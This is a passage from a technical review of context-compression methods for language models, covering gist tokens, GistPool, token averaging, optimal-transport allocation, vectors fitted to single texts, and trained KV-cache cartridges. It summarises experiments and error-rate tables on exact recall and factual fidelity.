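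Lindqvist and Orvieto then repeated sentences within the training texts and weighted the loss with a version of Fang and colleagues' method. Doing this only in the last fifth of training brought the loss on distant repeats of rare pairs down to that of a full-attention model with ordinary training, but made general prediction slightly worse. Better training helped the models use the memory they had, but in tests with arbitrary pairs, the number a model could learn to recall still grew roughly in proportion to the size of its memory.

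## Why gist tokens fail to copy even when nothing is compressed

To test whether gist tokens fail for lack of space, researchers can use as many of them as there are tokens in the text. At this 1× ratio, the gist tokens take up as much of the KV cache as the text did, so the model could keep everything by copying each token into its own gist token. In *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting*, Petrov and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model this way. On two of their six datasets, it did about as badly as a model that wasn't given the text.

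### Gisting at 1×

They used Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and the attention mask from Mu and colleagues' experiment. They placed all the gist tokens after the text and trained the model to predict the answer. Alpaca+ consists of short instructions, as before. The other five datasets contain questions about Wikipedia paragraphs (SQuAD and DROP), passages from English exams in China (RACE), plot summaries (NarrativeQA) and fairy tales (FairytaleQA). They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a larger model, to check each answer against the full text.

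This table gives the share of wrong answers:

| Dataset | Average tokens compressed | Full text | Gisting at 1× | No text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca+ | 20 | 38.0% | 33.4% | 93.6% |
| SQuAD | 163 | 5.6% | 15.4% | 73.2% |
| DROP | 305 | 19.8% | 58.0% | 68.4% |
| RACE | 350 | 8.8% | 35.6% | 36.6% |
| NarrativeQA | 732 | 10.4% | 33.0% | 83.2% |
| FairytaleQA | 3,475 | 28.2% | 73.6% | 73.6% |

(Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests about 500 judged answers per test. Differences of two or three points therefore mean little.)

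Gisting worked on short instructions, as Mu and colleagues had found, but failed on passages of only a few hundred tokens. Using a tenth as many gist tokens hardly changed the error rate on DROP (55.6%) or FairytaleQA (70.8%) and lowered it to 30.4% on RACE, so lack of space can't be the main problem on these datasets.

### Averaging neighbouring tokens

Petrov and colleagues compared gisting with a method that has no gist tokens. It replaces the stored vectors of each group of neighbouring tokens with their average, using groups of two at 2× compression and ten at 10×. The averaging involves no learning, though they fine-tuned the model to answer from the averages.

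Averaging roughly halved the error rate on three datasets. At 5× compression, the rate fell from 24.6% to 10.4% on SQuAD, from 30.0% to 14.6% on RACE and from 39.4% to 16.0% on NarrativeQA. Averaging also helped on DROP, and on FairytaleQA at low ratios, but at 50× it did no better than gisting on FairytaleQA. It was slightly worse on Alpaca+, perhaps because some instructions are so short that they collapse into a single vector.

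Suppose a model stores the digit 4 as the vector (4, 0) and the digit 7 as (0, 4). The average of the vectors for the string 47 is (2, 2). A decoder with both vectors can determine that the string contains one 4 and one 7, since 44 would give (4, 0) and 77 would give (0, 4). But 74 also gives (2, 2), so the order is lost. And if the vector for 5 is (2, 2), the string 55 has the same average.

Real vectors have far more numbers, which makes such coincidences less likely. The order can also survive, because a token's hidden state depends on the tokens before it. Suppose that 7 becomes (1, 4) when it follows a 4, and 4 becomes (3, 2) when it follows a 7. Then

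47 → ½[(4, 0) + (1, 4)] = (2.5, 2)

74 → ½[(0, 4) + (3, 2)] = (1.5, 3)

and the decoder can tell them apart. Larger groups make this harder. Replacing a (4, 0) with a (0, 4) moves the average of a pair by (−2, 2), but it moves the average of ten tokens by only (−0.4, 0.4). This fits the gradual decline on SQuAD, where the error rate with averaging was 6.8% at 2×, 10.4% at 5× and 17.6% at 10×.

Other researchers have since found the same advantage for averaging. In *No Mean Feat*, Feldman and Artzi tested six models on reading comprehension, and averaging beat appended gist tokens on all six at 4× compression. With Qwen3-8B, averaging scored 71.7 F1, compared with 67.0 for gist tokens and 74.3 for the full text. Part of the advantage probably came from letting the text's tokens attend in both directions before averaging. Appended gist tokens also improved, to 69.2, when they could all attend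 to one another, which may help them divide up the text. Averaging also consistently beat appended tokens in the much larger comparison of designs in *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*.

### Three possible causes

In principle, a trained compressor could learn to copy or average by itself. Petrov and colleagues looked for three obstacles and tried a remedy for each.

The first is that information from the text reaches the question's tokens one layer later than the model was trained to use it. In an ordinary model, the question's tokens at layer 11 attend to layer 10's output for the text. With gisting, the gist tokens collect that information at layer 11, so the question's tokens can't get it from them until layer 12. The remedy is to move the gist tokens' stored vectors down one layer before the model processes the question.

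Another possible obstacle is that the same weights are used both to compress the prompt and to answer questions. Copying requires large, systematic changes to the matrices that compute queries, keys and values, but changing them too much would damage the model's ability to answer questions. Petrov and colleagues therefore trained a second set of weights just for compression.

Finally, an appended gist token can attend to the whole text and may have trouble picking out its own small part. The fix is to interleave the gist tokens with the text and limit each to the last five groups of tokens, about 25 tokens at 5× compression. GistPool, the final method, combines all three changes.

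They also tested the changes separately. These are the error rates at 1×:

| Version | SQuAD | DROP | RACE | NarrativeQA | FairytaleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gisting | 15.4% | 58.0% | 35.6% | 33.0% | 73.6% |
| Layer shift only | 15.6% | 57.2% | 33.3% | 27.4% | 75.4% |
| Separate weights only | 16.8% | 43.2% | 23.7% | 33.6% | 64.0% |
| Interleaving and limited attention only | 7.6% | 34.4% | 21.4% | 20.0% | 76.6% |
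| Separate weights, interleaving and limited attention | 6.4% | 28.2% | 16.6% | 18.2% | 57.8% |
| All three changes (GistPool) | 7.0% | 30.2% | 14.5% | 18.0% | 59.6% |
| Full text | 5.6% | 19.8% | 8.8% | 10.4% | 28.2% |

The layer shift made little difference, either alone or as the last of the three changes. The model seems able to adapt to the delay. Separate weights helped on DROP, RACE and FairytaleQA, but Petrov and colleagues also trained those weights at ten times the learning rate, so the higher learning rate may explain part of the gain. Interleaving with limited attention brought the largest improvement on SQuAD, DROP and NarrativeQA, but it didn't help on FairytaleQA unless the model also had separate weights.

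### Finding the right part of the text

To study the attention problem in isolation, Petrov and colleagues trained a single Transformer layer to copy up to 128 vectors into the same number of gist tokens. When every input had the same length and the vectors came from Gemma's vocabulary, nearly every copy was closest to the right original. When the length varied between 64 and 128, only about 3% of copies were closest to the right original. Accuracy rose to 100% with a mask that let each gist token attend only to the vector it had to copy.

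The likely reason is that Gemma's attention represents position by the distance between tokens. At 1×, an appended gist token must attend to a token as many places back as the text is long, so the right distance changes from one text to the next. An interleaved gist token always comes right after the part of the text it copies. Giving all the gist tokens the same position number makes the distance to each original token independent of the text's length. When the researchers did this, accuracy with the vocabulary vectors rose to 95% or more. A full model may do better than this single layer because its lower layers could compute the text's length first.

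There is also a mathematical limit on how sharply attention can focus. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that the weight on any one token is at most

e^δ / n

where n is the number of tokens and δ is the difference between the highest and lowest attention scores. If δ stays bounded, the weight on every token must shrink towards zero as the text grows. They fed about 4,000 tokens of code to Gemma 2B, an earlier model, and found an average δ of 5.69. Since e^5.69 is about 296, a typical head reading an average fairy tale of 3,475 tokens could put at most 8.5% of its attention on one token.

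But δ varies a lot between heads. The largest in Gemma 2B was 14.78, and for that head the formula sets no limit until the text exceeds 2.6 million tokens. Petrov and colleagues give a related proof that attention with bounded weights can't pick out a single position in a sufficiently long text. They don't calculate how long the text must be, so the proof doesn't explain a failure at 350 tokens.

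Models with full attention can copy long identifiers perfectly without contradicting the proof, because they can find each piece by its content instead of its position, as Jelassi and colleagues described. Gist tokens can't easily use that method because the compressor fills them all in parallel, so the previous token's place in the text isn't yet known when the next one is filled.

Gist tokens can learn to divide a text among themselves if training is long enough. *Cognitive Chunking for Soft Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined a compressor whose appended gist tokens could attend to everything. After 1,000 training steps their attention was diffuse, but after 90,000 each gist token attended mostly to its own block of text. Restricting each gist token to its block from the start worked better. At 16× compression, the restricted compressor beat the unrestricted one's best result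 with about 40% less training time. The training passages averaged only about 260 tokens, so longer texts may be harder to divide.

A test by Petrov and colleagues suggests that the position of the gist tokens matters more than the limit on their attention. At 5× compression, they let GistPool's interleaved gist tokens attend to all the earlier text instead of only the last five groups. The loss on the answers fell slightly, from 0.770 to 0.741 on DROP, from 1.223 to 1.163 on FairytaleQA and from 0.408 to 0.392 on SQuAD. So a gist token doesn't seem to need limited attention as long as it comes right after the text it has to cover. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that interleaved gist tokens do much better than appended ones.

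### Where GistPool falls short

GistPool had a clear advantage over averaging only at higher compression ratios. These are the error rates at 2× and 10×:

| Dataset | Gisting, 2× | Averaging, 2× | GistPool, 2× | Gisting, 10× | Averaging, 10× | GistPool, 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 17.2% | 6.8% | 6.0% | 28.0% | 17.6% | 13.6% |
| DROP | 59.0% | 29.8% | 30.3% | 55.6% | 42.6% | 34.2% |
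| RACE | 35.8% | 11.4% | 15.2% | 30.4% | 18.0% | 12.2% |
| NarrativeQA | 35.8% | 8.6% | 19.8% | 44.8% | 25.8% | 16.4% |
| FairytaleQA | 71.6% | 37.2% | 52.8% | 70.8% | 58.0% | 58.2% |

GistPool did better with the larger Gemma 2 9B. At 10× compression, its error rate on DROP was 22.4%, compared with 41.6% for averaging, 57.2% for gisting and 12.2% for the full text. Plain gisting didn't benefit from the larger model. On RACE, its error rate at 2× compression was 33.5%, higher than the 24.8% for a 9B model that wasn't given the text.

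At 1×, GistPool comes close to matching the full text on SQuAD but not on DROP or FairytaleQA, although Petrov and colleagues write that it matches "almost perfectly". With the 2B model, its error rate was 30.2% on DROP, against 19.8% for the full text, and 59.6% on FairytaleQA, against 28.2%. DROP is the dataset that depends most on exact details. One of its questions gives a county's census figures and asks how many more people there are than families, so the model has to subtract 32,292 from 120,546 and get every digit right.

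For FairytaleQA, they suggest that the errors come partly from Gemma 2's design. Every other layer can attend only to the last 4,096 tokens, so interleaved gist tokens from the start of a long story may be out of reach. This can't be the whole explanation, because the error rate is still 53.2% at 5×, where an average story and its gist tokens come to about 4,170 tokens and little is out of reach.

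The gist tokens' starting vectors are another likely cause. Mu and colleagues used copies of one gist token, but Petrov and colleagues gave each gist token its own learned starting vector. For FairytaleQA at 1×, the model must learn thousands of new vectors from only 8,548 training examples, and those near the end of the sequence get the least training. When GistPool used one shared vector instead, its error rate on FairytaleQA at 5× fell from 53.2% to 43.2%. Petrov and colleagues didn't try a shared vector with plain gisting, but undertrained vectors may also explain some of its failure on long texts.

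GistPool's separate weights double the size of the model, although Petrov and colleagues expect that smaller add-on matrices, such as LoRA, would be enough. The trained models also don't transfer well between datasets. At 5× compression, GistPool got 9.8% of SQuAD's questions wrong after training on SQuAD, but 57.8% after training on RACE. The fine-tuned models may have learned each dataset's style of answer. Compression probably isn't the main reason, because averaging, which has no learned compression step, transferred even worse.

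### Gist tokens that cover the same words

Ye and colleagues found overlap in ICAE's attention across 1,000 SQuAD passages, which is another sign that gist tokens divide up the text badly. In one passage, the gist tokens concentrated on the name "Broncos", while most of them ignored "Marcus" and the number 4.

Each gist token's attention weights add up to one, independently of the other gist tokens. They can therefore all attend to the same useful word, and nothing directs any of them to words the others have missed.

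This version of ICAE always produces 128 gist tokens. SQuAD passages average about 160 tokens, so it compressed them by only about 1.3×, yet with Llama-3.2-3B its F1 score was 62.5, compared with 88.4 for the full text. On another dataset, passages are about 30 tokens long, so ICAE had about four gist tokens for every token of text. It scored 82.1 there, compared with 86.7 for the full text. So trouble with copying isn't specific to Petrov and colleagues' model or training.

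*AdmTree* (2025) offers indirect evidence of a similar problem in Activation Beacon, which interleaves its gist tokens. Across tasks that involved repeating different parts of a text, Activation Beacon's pattern of attention to its gist tokens varied less than AdmTree's did. That suggests the gist tokens had become similar in content, although attention weights don't directly show what a vector contains.

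### The last layer as a poor source

ICAE saves only the gist tokens' hidden states from the last layer. Ye and colleagues tested which layer holds the most useful information. They took the hidden states of ordinary text from one layer at a time, averaged them in groups of four, and trained a small network to convert the averages into input for a decoder. The decoder's answers were worst when the states came from the last layer. The best layer depended on the task, and middle layers worked better for questions whose answers are phrases in the text.

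Ye and colleagues' method, ComprExIT, combines all the layers. With Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, it had an average F1 score of 66.6. Using only layer 9 lowered the score to 63.9, and using only the last layer lowered it to 49.4. A plausible reason for the larger drop is that the last layer specializes in predicting the next token, which doesn't require keeping everything about the current one.

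ComprExIT doesn't train the model that reads the text, though, so that model's last layer stays specialized in this way. ICAE does train its compressor, which could learn to keep more information in the last layer. The problem also matters less for methods that save keys and values at every layer, because their decoders can read from all of them.

### Sharing out the text

ComprExIT first combines each token's hidden states from all layers into a single vector, with weights that depend on the token. It then uses optimal transport to set how much of each token goes to each gist token. Optimal transport is a mathematical method for problems such as moving goods from warehouses with fixed stocks to shops with fixed orders at the lowest total cost.

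Here the tokens are the warehouses and the gist tokens are the shops. If Πₜₖ is the amount that token t sends to gist token k, and Cₜₖ is the cost of sending it, the method minimizes

Σₜ Σₖ Πₜₖ Cₜₖ

subject to

Σₖ Πₜₖ = ρₜ for every token t

Σₜ Πₜₖ = 1/K for every gist token k

ρₜ is the token's stock, which the model learns to set according to how important the token is, and K is the number of gist tokens. The cost is low when a token's vector resembles the average of the stretch of text that the gist token starts from, so most of each token usually goes to a gist token nearby.

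Suppose that two gist tokens have to cover the words "Marcus scored four goals":

| Token | Stock | Sent to G1 | Sent to G2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| scored | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| four | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| goals | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With ordinary attention, both gist tokens could put nearly all their weight on "Marcus", leaving almost none for "four". Here "Marcus" has a stock of only 0.3, so the gist tokens have to fill the rest of their capacity from other words. Details can still be lost, because the model can assign a token a stock close to zero.

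Each gist token is then a weighted average of what it received, passed through a small network. This makes ComprExIT closer to Petrov and colleagues' averaging than to gisting, except that its weights are learned instead of equal.

### What ComprExIT gained

Ye and colleagues compared ComprExIT with ICAE, 500xCompressor and Activation Beacon on six sets of questions at 4× compression. With Llama-3.2-1B, ComprExIT had an average F1 score of 66.6, compared with 56.2 for ICAE, a relative gain of 18.5%. The gain shrank to 10.6% with a 3B model and 8.6% with an 8B model. When they replaced optimal transport with attention to nearby tokens, the 1B model scored 61.9, so the coordinated allocation from optimal transport accounts for a little under half of the improvement over ICAE.

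The average F1 score is almost the same as with the full text, but exact match shows a larger loss. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B:

| Method | Average F1 | Average exact match | SQuAD exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 73.4 | 62.3 | 80.4 |
| ComprExIT | 72.9 | 59.0 | 59.3 |
| ICAE | 65.9 | 53.2 | 48.5 |

On SQuAD, where the answers are phrases from the passage, ComprExIT's exact-match score was about a quarter lower than the full-text model's. This loss doesn't show in the averages because ComprExIT scored higher than the full-text model on some other datasets, such as SearchQA (84.4 against 78.4 on F1). Compression can't add information, so those results probably reflect a weak baseline, since Ye and colleagues trained only a few vectors at the start of the input for the full-text model.

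The tests of ComprExIT also covered six other sets of questions, summarization, fact-checking and sentence sentiment classification. Most contexts were at most 512 tokens long, and none of the tasks required the model to output an arbitrary string.

The closest thing to a recall test used a new decoder to rebuild the text, trained from scratch so that it had no prior knowledge of language. Its average loss per token was 0.64 with ComprExIT's vectors and 4.29 with ICAE's, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 53% and 1.4% for the correct token. ComprExIT preserves much more of the text, but an average loss doesn't show how often a whole serial number would be reproduced correctly.

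## How much text a few vectors can hold when they are fitted to it

When gist tokens lose a serial number, either they lack the capacity to hold it or the compressor failed to store it in them. Researchers can separate these explanations by fitting the vectors directly to one text, without a compressor. Wingate and colleagues had done this with single prompts, but only to imitate a prompt's effect. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues tried to recover the text itself in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025).

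### Fitting one vector to one text

Kuratov and colleagues put a vector of random numbers in front of a text, and the model reads it like a token's input embedding. The model predicts each token from the vector and the correct tokens before it. Gradient descent then changes the vector, but not the model, to make the correct tokens more probable. This update repeats up to 5,000 times, or until every prediction is right, and the whole process takes up to 20 minutes on one A100 GPU. The finished vector works only for that text.

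They fitted vectors to 50 passages at each of a series of lengths and recorded the longest length at which the model got more than 99% of tokens right. Some passages came from old books, and others were words picked at random from a list of 100,000. (Pythia is a family of older research models.)

| Model | Tokens, books | Tokens, random words | Bits removed, books | Bits removed, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
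| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 | 3,383 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

The 8B model's limit on books lies somewhere between 1,568 and 2,048, the next length tested. Memorization of the books doesn't explain the result, because it did equally well on fan fiction that appeared online after the model's release.

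The result for random words is more surprising, because ICAE restored almost none of its random text with one vector for every four tokens. But ICAE was tested on random tokens, while Kuratov and colleagues used random words. A rare word often splits into several tokens, and the later ones are easier to guess from the first, which Kuratov and colleagues say may slightly inflate their figures.

### Mistakes at the start

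The model always had the correct preceding tokens, so one mistake couldn't affect the next prediction. In *Progressive Cramming* (2026), Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues repeated the 1,568-token experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and got 99.96% of tokens right on this measure. When the model had to continue from its own output, average accuracy fell to 40%. The results varied so much that the model must have reproduced some texts almost completely and others hardly at all.

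In runs that reached only about 99%, the mistakes nearly always started in the first two tokens, where the model has little or no preceding text, and everything after them was also wrong.

Tarasov and colleagues therefore fitted the vector to the first token alone until the model reproduced it, then to the first two, and so on. They stopped when they could no longer get a perfect result within a fixed number of steps. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B could write out an average of 1,438 tokens unaided. So the original figure was only slightly too high, though the limit varied a lot from text to text.

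### What sets the limit

Kuratov and colleagues found that the limit depends on how hard the text is to predict, not on its length. They measured a text's total uncertainty in bits by adding up the negative log probabilities of its tokens, the same values that perplexity averages. A token the model gives a probability of one half adds 1 bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand adds about 10. The "bits removed" in the table are how much the vector lowers this total.

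When a text was too long to reproduce, a vector removed about the same number of bits whatever the text's length. The model perfectly reproduced any text with fewer total bits than that. This explains why the 8B model could reproduce twice as many tokens of a book as of random words, even though the vector removed between 4,500 and 4,900 bits in both cases. The rule is less exact for the Pythia models, where the vector removed at least a quarter more bits from random words than from books.

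The number of bits also depends heavily on the decoder. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B both read vectors of 2,048 numbers, but Llama got more than three times as many tokens out of one. Tarasov and colleagues kept only the first few layers of Llama-3.1-8B and briefly retrained what was left. With one layer it could reproduce 97 tokens, with two 184 and with four 400, compared with 1,438 for the whole model. The vector was the same size each time. (More layers didn't always help. The smaller SmolLM2 reproduced 455 tokens with its first eight layers and 335 with all 24.)

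The limit rose almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector. Kuratov and colleagues estimate that 128 vectors would let the 8B model reproduce all of *The Hobbit*, but they didn't test this.

### Why the bit count is only a ceiling

In Llama-3.1-8B, one input vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each:

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

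At 17 bits or slightly less for each token from the vocabulary of 128,256, the text takes at most

1,568 × 16.97 ≈ 26,600 bits.

By this count a vector could specify about 3,860 arbitrary tokens, even if the decoder could predict none of them. In practice the decoder predicts much of the text, and the vector supplied only about 4,900 bits, or 7% of its raw size.

A better method may not be able to use the other 93%. A file can give every pattern of bits a different meaning, but the model has to compute with the vector as an input. Changing the last bit of one number probably affects the model's predictions too little for that bit to store anything reliably.

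Many different vectors also produce the same text. When Kuratov and colleagues fitted vectors to one text from different random starting points, the results were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. Each doubling of the number of vectors that produce the same text reduces capacity by one bit.

Replacing the text with one vector shrinks the KV cache from 196 MiB to 128 KiB, but it doesn't save disk space. The vector takes up 8 KiB, while 1,568 tokens of English are about 6 KiB of plain text, which ordinary file compression can halve.

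### Which errors a task forgives

Kuratov and colleagues counted every wrong token as an error, but most tasks can be done with some tokens wrong. Rate–distortion theory gives the fewest bits (the rate) needed to represent something with an acceptable amount of error (the distortion). That minimum depends on what counts as an error. Classifying a report as being about a fire, a flood, a theft or a power cut takes only 2 bits. An eight-digit number takes about 27 bits, and a random identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits takes 128. The same compressed text can therefore hold enough information for a summary but too little to reproduce an identifier.

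*What to Keep, What to Forget* gives a lower limit on the error rate when a memory is too small for the task:

error rate ≥ (H − B − 1) / log₂ N

Here H is the uncertainty of the answer in bits once the question is known, B is the size of the memory in bits, and N is the number of possible answers. For a random 128-bit identifier and a 64-bit memory, the error rate must be at least (128 − 64 − 1) / 128, or 49%. The model would in fact be wrong almost every time, because 64 bits can distinguish only 2⁶⁴ of the 2¹²⁸ possible identifiers.

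The compressor usually has to work before anyone has asked a question. If a document contains 100 such identifiers and the question could be about any of them, the memory needs 12,800 bits instead of 128. *What to Keep, What to Forget* puts the extra memory needed when the question is unknown at the uncertainty of the question, which is only 6.6 bits for 100 equally likely questions. That is far too low here, because the identifiers have nothing in common and the memory has to hold them all.

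Even so, one identifier takes up less than 3% of the 4,900 bits that Kuratov and colleagues stored in a single vector, so lack of room is unlikely to be why a compressor loses the only serial number in a page of ordinary text.

### A small cache fitted to a long document

*Cartridges*, by Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, fits gist tokens to documents of 100,000 tokens or more. A cartridge is a set of gist tokens that exist only as keys and values at every layer. Training adjusts these keys and values directly and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Starting from the keys and values of the document's first tokens gave 55.3% accuracy on questions about patient records, compared with 29.9% when starting from random numbers.

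They first trained the cartridge to predict the document's text. The model could then recite a financial report almost perfectly with 107 times less memory than the full cache, but it was bad at answering other kinds of question about the report. They therefore replaced the text with conversations about it, a method they call self-study:

1. Take a chunk of 512 to 4,096 tokens from the document.
2. Give the model the chunk and a general request, such as to ask a question about it, to summarize it or to put its facts into a structured format.
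3. Have the model write a question or instruction and then respond to it, with the chunk still in its context.
4. Train the cartridge so that the model makes the same predictions with the cartridge as it did with the chunk.

The last step is context distillation, but it trains the cartridge instead of the model's weights. Each conversation covers only a small part of the document, so the document can be longer than the model's context window.

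Across three tests, cartridges worked as well as giving the model the full text and used 38.6 times less memory on average. The saving was about 10× for patient records and up to 100× for research papers. The third test was translating from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, using a 484,000-token textbook. Llama 8B can read only 128K (131,072) tokens at once. With a cartridge for the whole book, it scored 11 points higher on chrF, a measure of matching character sequences, than it did when reading the first 130,000 tokens.

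None of these tests requires an exact string. The questions about patients are multiple choice, the score for research papers is the probability of a reference answer, and chrF gives partial credit.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Compaction with Test-Time Training*, tested exact recall with a similar method. They chose a small set of entries from the document's KV cache and adjusted them, first to match the full cache's attention outputs and then to match the model's predictions on 480 general prompts. On RULER at 32× compression, Qwen3-1.7B scored 96.7% with this method and 40.0% with a strong eviction method. Looking up a number in a long phone book was harder. At 16×, accuracy was 87.8% for a 4K-token phone book and 70.5% for a 16K-token one, and at 64× it was close to zero.

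At 64× compression, a 16K-token phone book still gets an average of 256 key–value pairs in every layer and head, far more raw storage than its numbers need. The problem may be the training, because the model's responses to the prompts were at most 24 tokens long. All 480 responses together contained less text than the phone book, so many of the numbers can't have appeared in them.

Fitting a cartridge that matches the full text takes about 30 minutes on eight H100 GPUs for Llama 8B, whereas reading the document once takes seconds. Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest training cartridges overnight, when computers are idle, for documents that many people will ask about. A hospital might do this for a long patient record, but it isn't worth doing for an email that someone will ask about once.

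### Questions about something else

Users may also ask a model with a loaded cartridge about things unrelated to the document. Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues at Apple tested this in *Cartridges++* (September 2026). The model did worse on general knowledge and following instructions than it did with no document, or even with the full document in its context. Eviction methods harmed these abilities much less, though they also kept less of the document.

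The model often treated the document as the source of its answer. With a cartridge of patient records loaded, Qwen3-4B said the Dalai Lama was born in 1955 instead of 1935, and it supported this with a quotation that does not appear in the records. Asked for a short biography of a made-up John Doe, the model said he had pancreatic cancer. That answer passed the instruction-following test, which checked only requirements such as the absence of commas.

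The most worrying result for anyone who needs exact facts is that a model with a cartridge rarely says when the loaded document can't answer a question. Laguna and colleagues asked 50 questions about patients and 50 about research papers other than the ones loaded. The model said that the information was missing in at most 10% of cases with a cartridge, compared with 36–98% with the full text, no text or an eviction method.

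Eyuboglu and colleagues had run a small check of this kind. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell only from 54.7% to 54.3% as the cartridge grew. But comparing a small cartridge with a large one doesn't show how much harm both do.

Laguna and colleagues blame the training data. Every conversation in self-study is about the document, so the loss doesn't discourage the model from using the cartridge when it's irrelevant. Telling the model to ignore the document unless it was relevant didn't reliably help, and neither did longer training.

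Two other changes helped. One was to take 1–5% of the training data from general conversations and train the cartridge to leave the model's answers to them unchanged. The other was to compare each question with the self-study questions and load the cartridge only if they were similar, which loaded it for over 90% of relevant questions and under 10% of irrelevant ones. So compression doesn't have to cause this harm.

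### Reciting a text and using it

A single vector fitted for recitation does even more obvious damage. Tarasov and colleagues fitted one to the opening of each question in HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, and put it in front of the question, leaving the original text in place. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, where guessing would give 25%. On a general-knowledge test that required written answers, the model produced almost nothing that the researchers could score. A random vector in the same place did hardly any harm.

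They then blocked attention to the fitted vector layer by layer, from the bottom up. Once the first several layers were blocked, accuracy on HellaSwag returned to normal, but the model could no longer recite the text. The vector seems to work by pushing the early layers towards one output, which interferes with anything else. This isn't surprising, since its training rewarded only recitation. Kuratov and colleagues' result shows that a vector can make a model write out 1,568 tokens, but not that the model can look up a date in that text or compare two dates.

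### From thousands of steps to one pass

Most gist-token systems can't take 20 minutes per text. Their compressor produces the vectors in a single pass over the text, without using the decoder's errors to correct them. Kuratov and colleagues put the best lossless compression by such systems at about 10×, compared with about 1,500× for a fitted vector.

Tarasov, Goncharova and Kuznetsov (2025), in *Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs*, show how wide the gap is in practice. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to write a fixed number of gist tokens after each sentence, using about 4 billion tokens of ordinary text, and tested it on a reduced version of *HELMET*:

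| Gist tokens per sentence | Recall | Questions about long documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 36.5 |
| 2 | 30% | 31.8 |
| 4 | 90% | 32.0 |
| 8 | 95% | 34.5 |
| Full attention, original model | 100% | 37.3 |

With one gist token per sentence, recall was almost zero, though the score on long documents was nearly as good as with full attention. Yet in Kuratov and colleagues' experiment, the same model reproduced 1,024 tokens, or dozens of sentences, from a single fitted vector. Each gist token had more storage than that vector, because the model kept its keys and values at every layer. The trained compressor therefore stored only a small part of the information that the decoder could have read.

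Part of the difficulty may be that compressors have no common code to learn. When Kuratov and colleagues mixed two vectors that each reproduced the same text, the results contained mistakes, so a compressor that learned the average of several good solutions would make mistakes too. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov and colleagues found a shared set of 256 directions from which they could build the vectors for 50 texts, and SmolLM2 could reproduce 742 tokens per text from those vectors. When they kept the same directions and fitted only the weights for combining them to 50 new texts, SmolLM2 reproduced about nine tokens per text.

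## Larger compressors that rewrite what they read

Trained compressors store far less than a decoder could read, but using a larger language model as the compressor can make recall less accurate. In *When Less is More*, Guo, Liu and colleagues at Baidu tested compressors of up to 90 billion parameters. With the largest ones, the reconstructed text usually overlapped more with the original, but it led to more wrong answers about what the original said.

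### Replaced facts and changed relations

Guo and colleagues describe two errors that leave a text fluent and on topic. One is fact replacement, which they call knowledge overwriting, where an unusual fact turns into a more common one. For example, "the white strawberry" becomes "the red strawberry", and a blue-banded bee becomes a honey bee. Deng and colleagues had found that compressors easily lose surprising facts, and in these examples plausible details replace the lost ones.

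The other error, called semantic drift in the paper, preserves the topic but changes who does what to whom. "Alice hit Bob" becomes "Bob hit Alice", and a bee that shakes pollen out of a flower becomes a flower that shakes pollen onto a bee.

The test for fact replacement used 1,954 passages from two collections, FaithEval and ConflictQA, that contradict general knowledge, for example by saying that Einstein was born in France. Each passage comes with a question about the altered fact. The possible answers include the one in the passage and others that would be plausible in the real world, so using general knowledge to fill in lost detail leads to a wrong answer.

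To test relations, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote 20 questions about each of 1,047 passages from web pages and FaithEval. Fifteen per passage have an exact phrase from the passage as their answer, and the other five have no answer in it. The questions ask, for example, who did something, what a pronoun refers to, or what a qualifier applies to. In one of the paper's examples, asking who the exception is reveals that "The dwarves are funny, except maybe Thorin" came back with Thorin as the funny one.

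### Nine models, one decoder

Guo and colleagues trained 27 compressors, one from each of nine models at 4×, 16× and 64× compression. They removed the image-processing parts of the two largest Llama models, so those compressors are somewhat smaller than their names suggest. Each compressor reads 256 tokens of web text and writes 64, 16 or 4 gist tokens, each saved as a single vector. The decoder is always the same frozen Llama model with 8 billion parameters. As with ICAE, they trained the compressors on both reconstruction and continuation.

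These are the BLEU scores for reconstruction and the accuracy on the two kinds of question:

| Compressor | BLEU, 4× | Altered facts, 4× | Relations, 4× | BLEU, 64× | Altered facts, 64× | Relations, 64× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
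| Qwen3 8B | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

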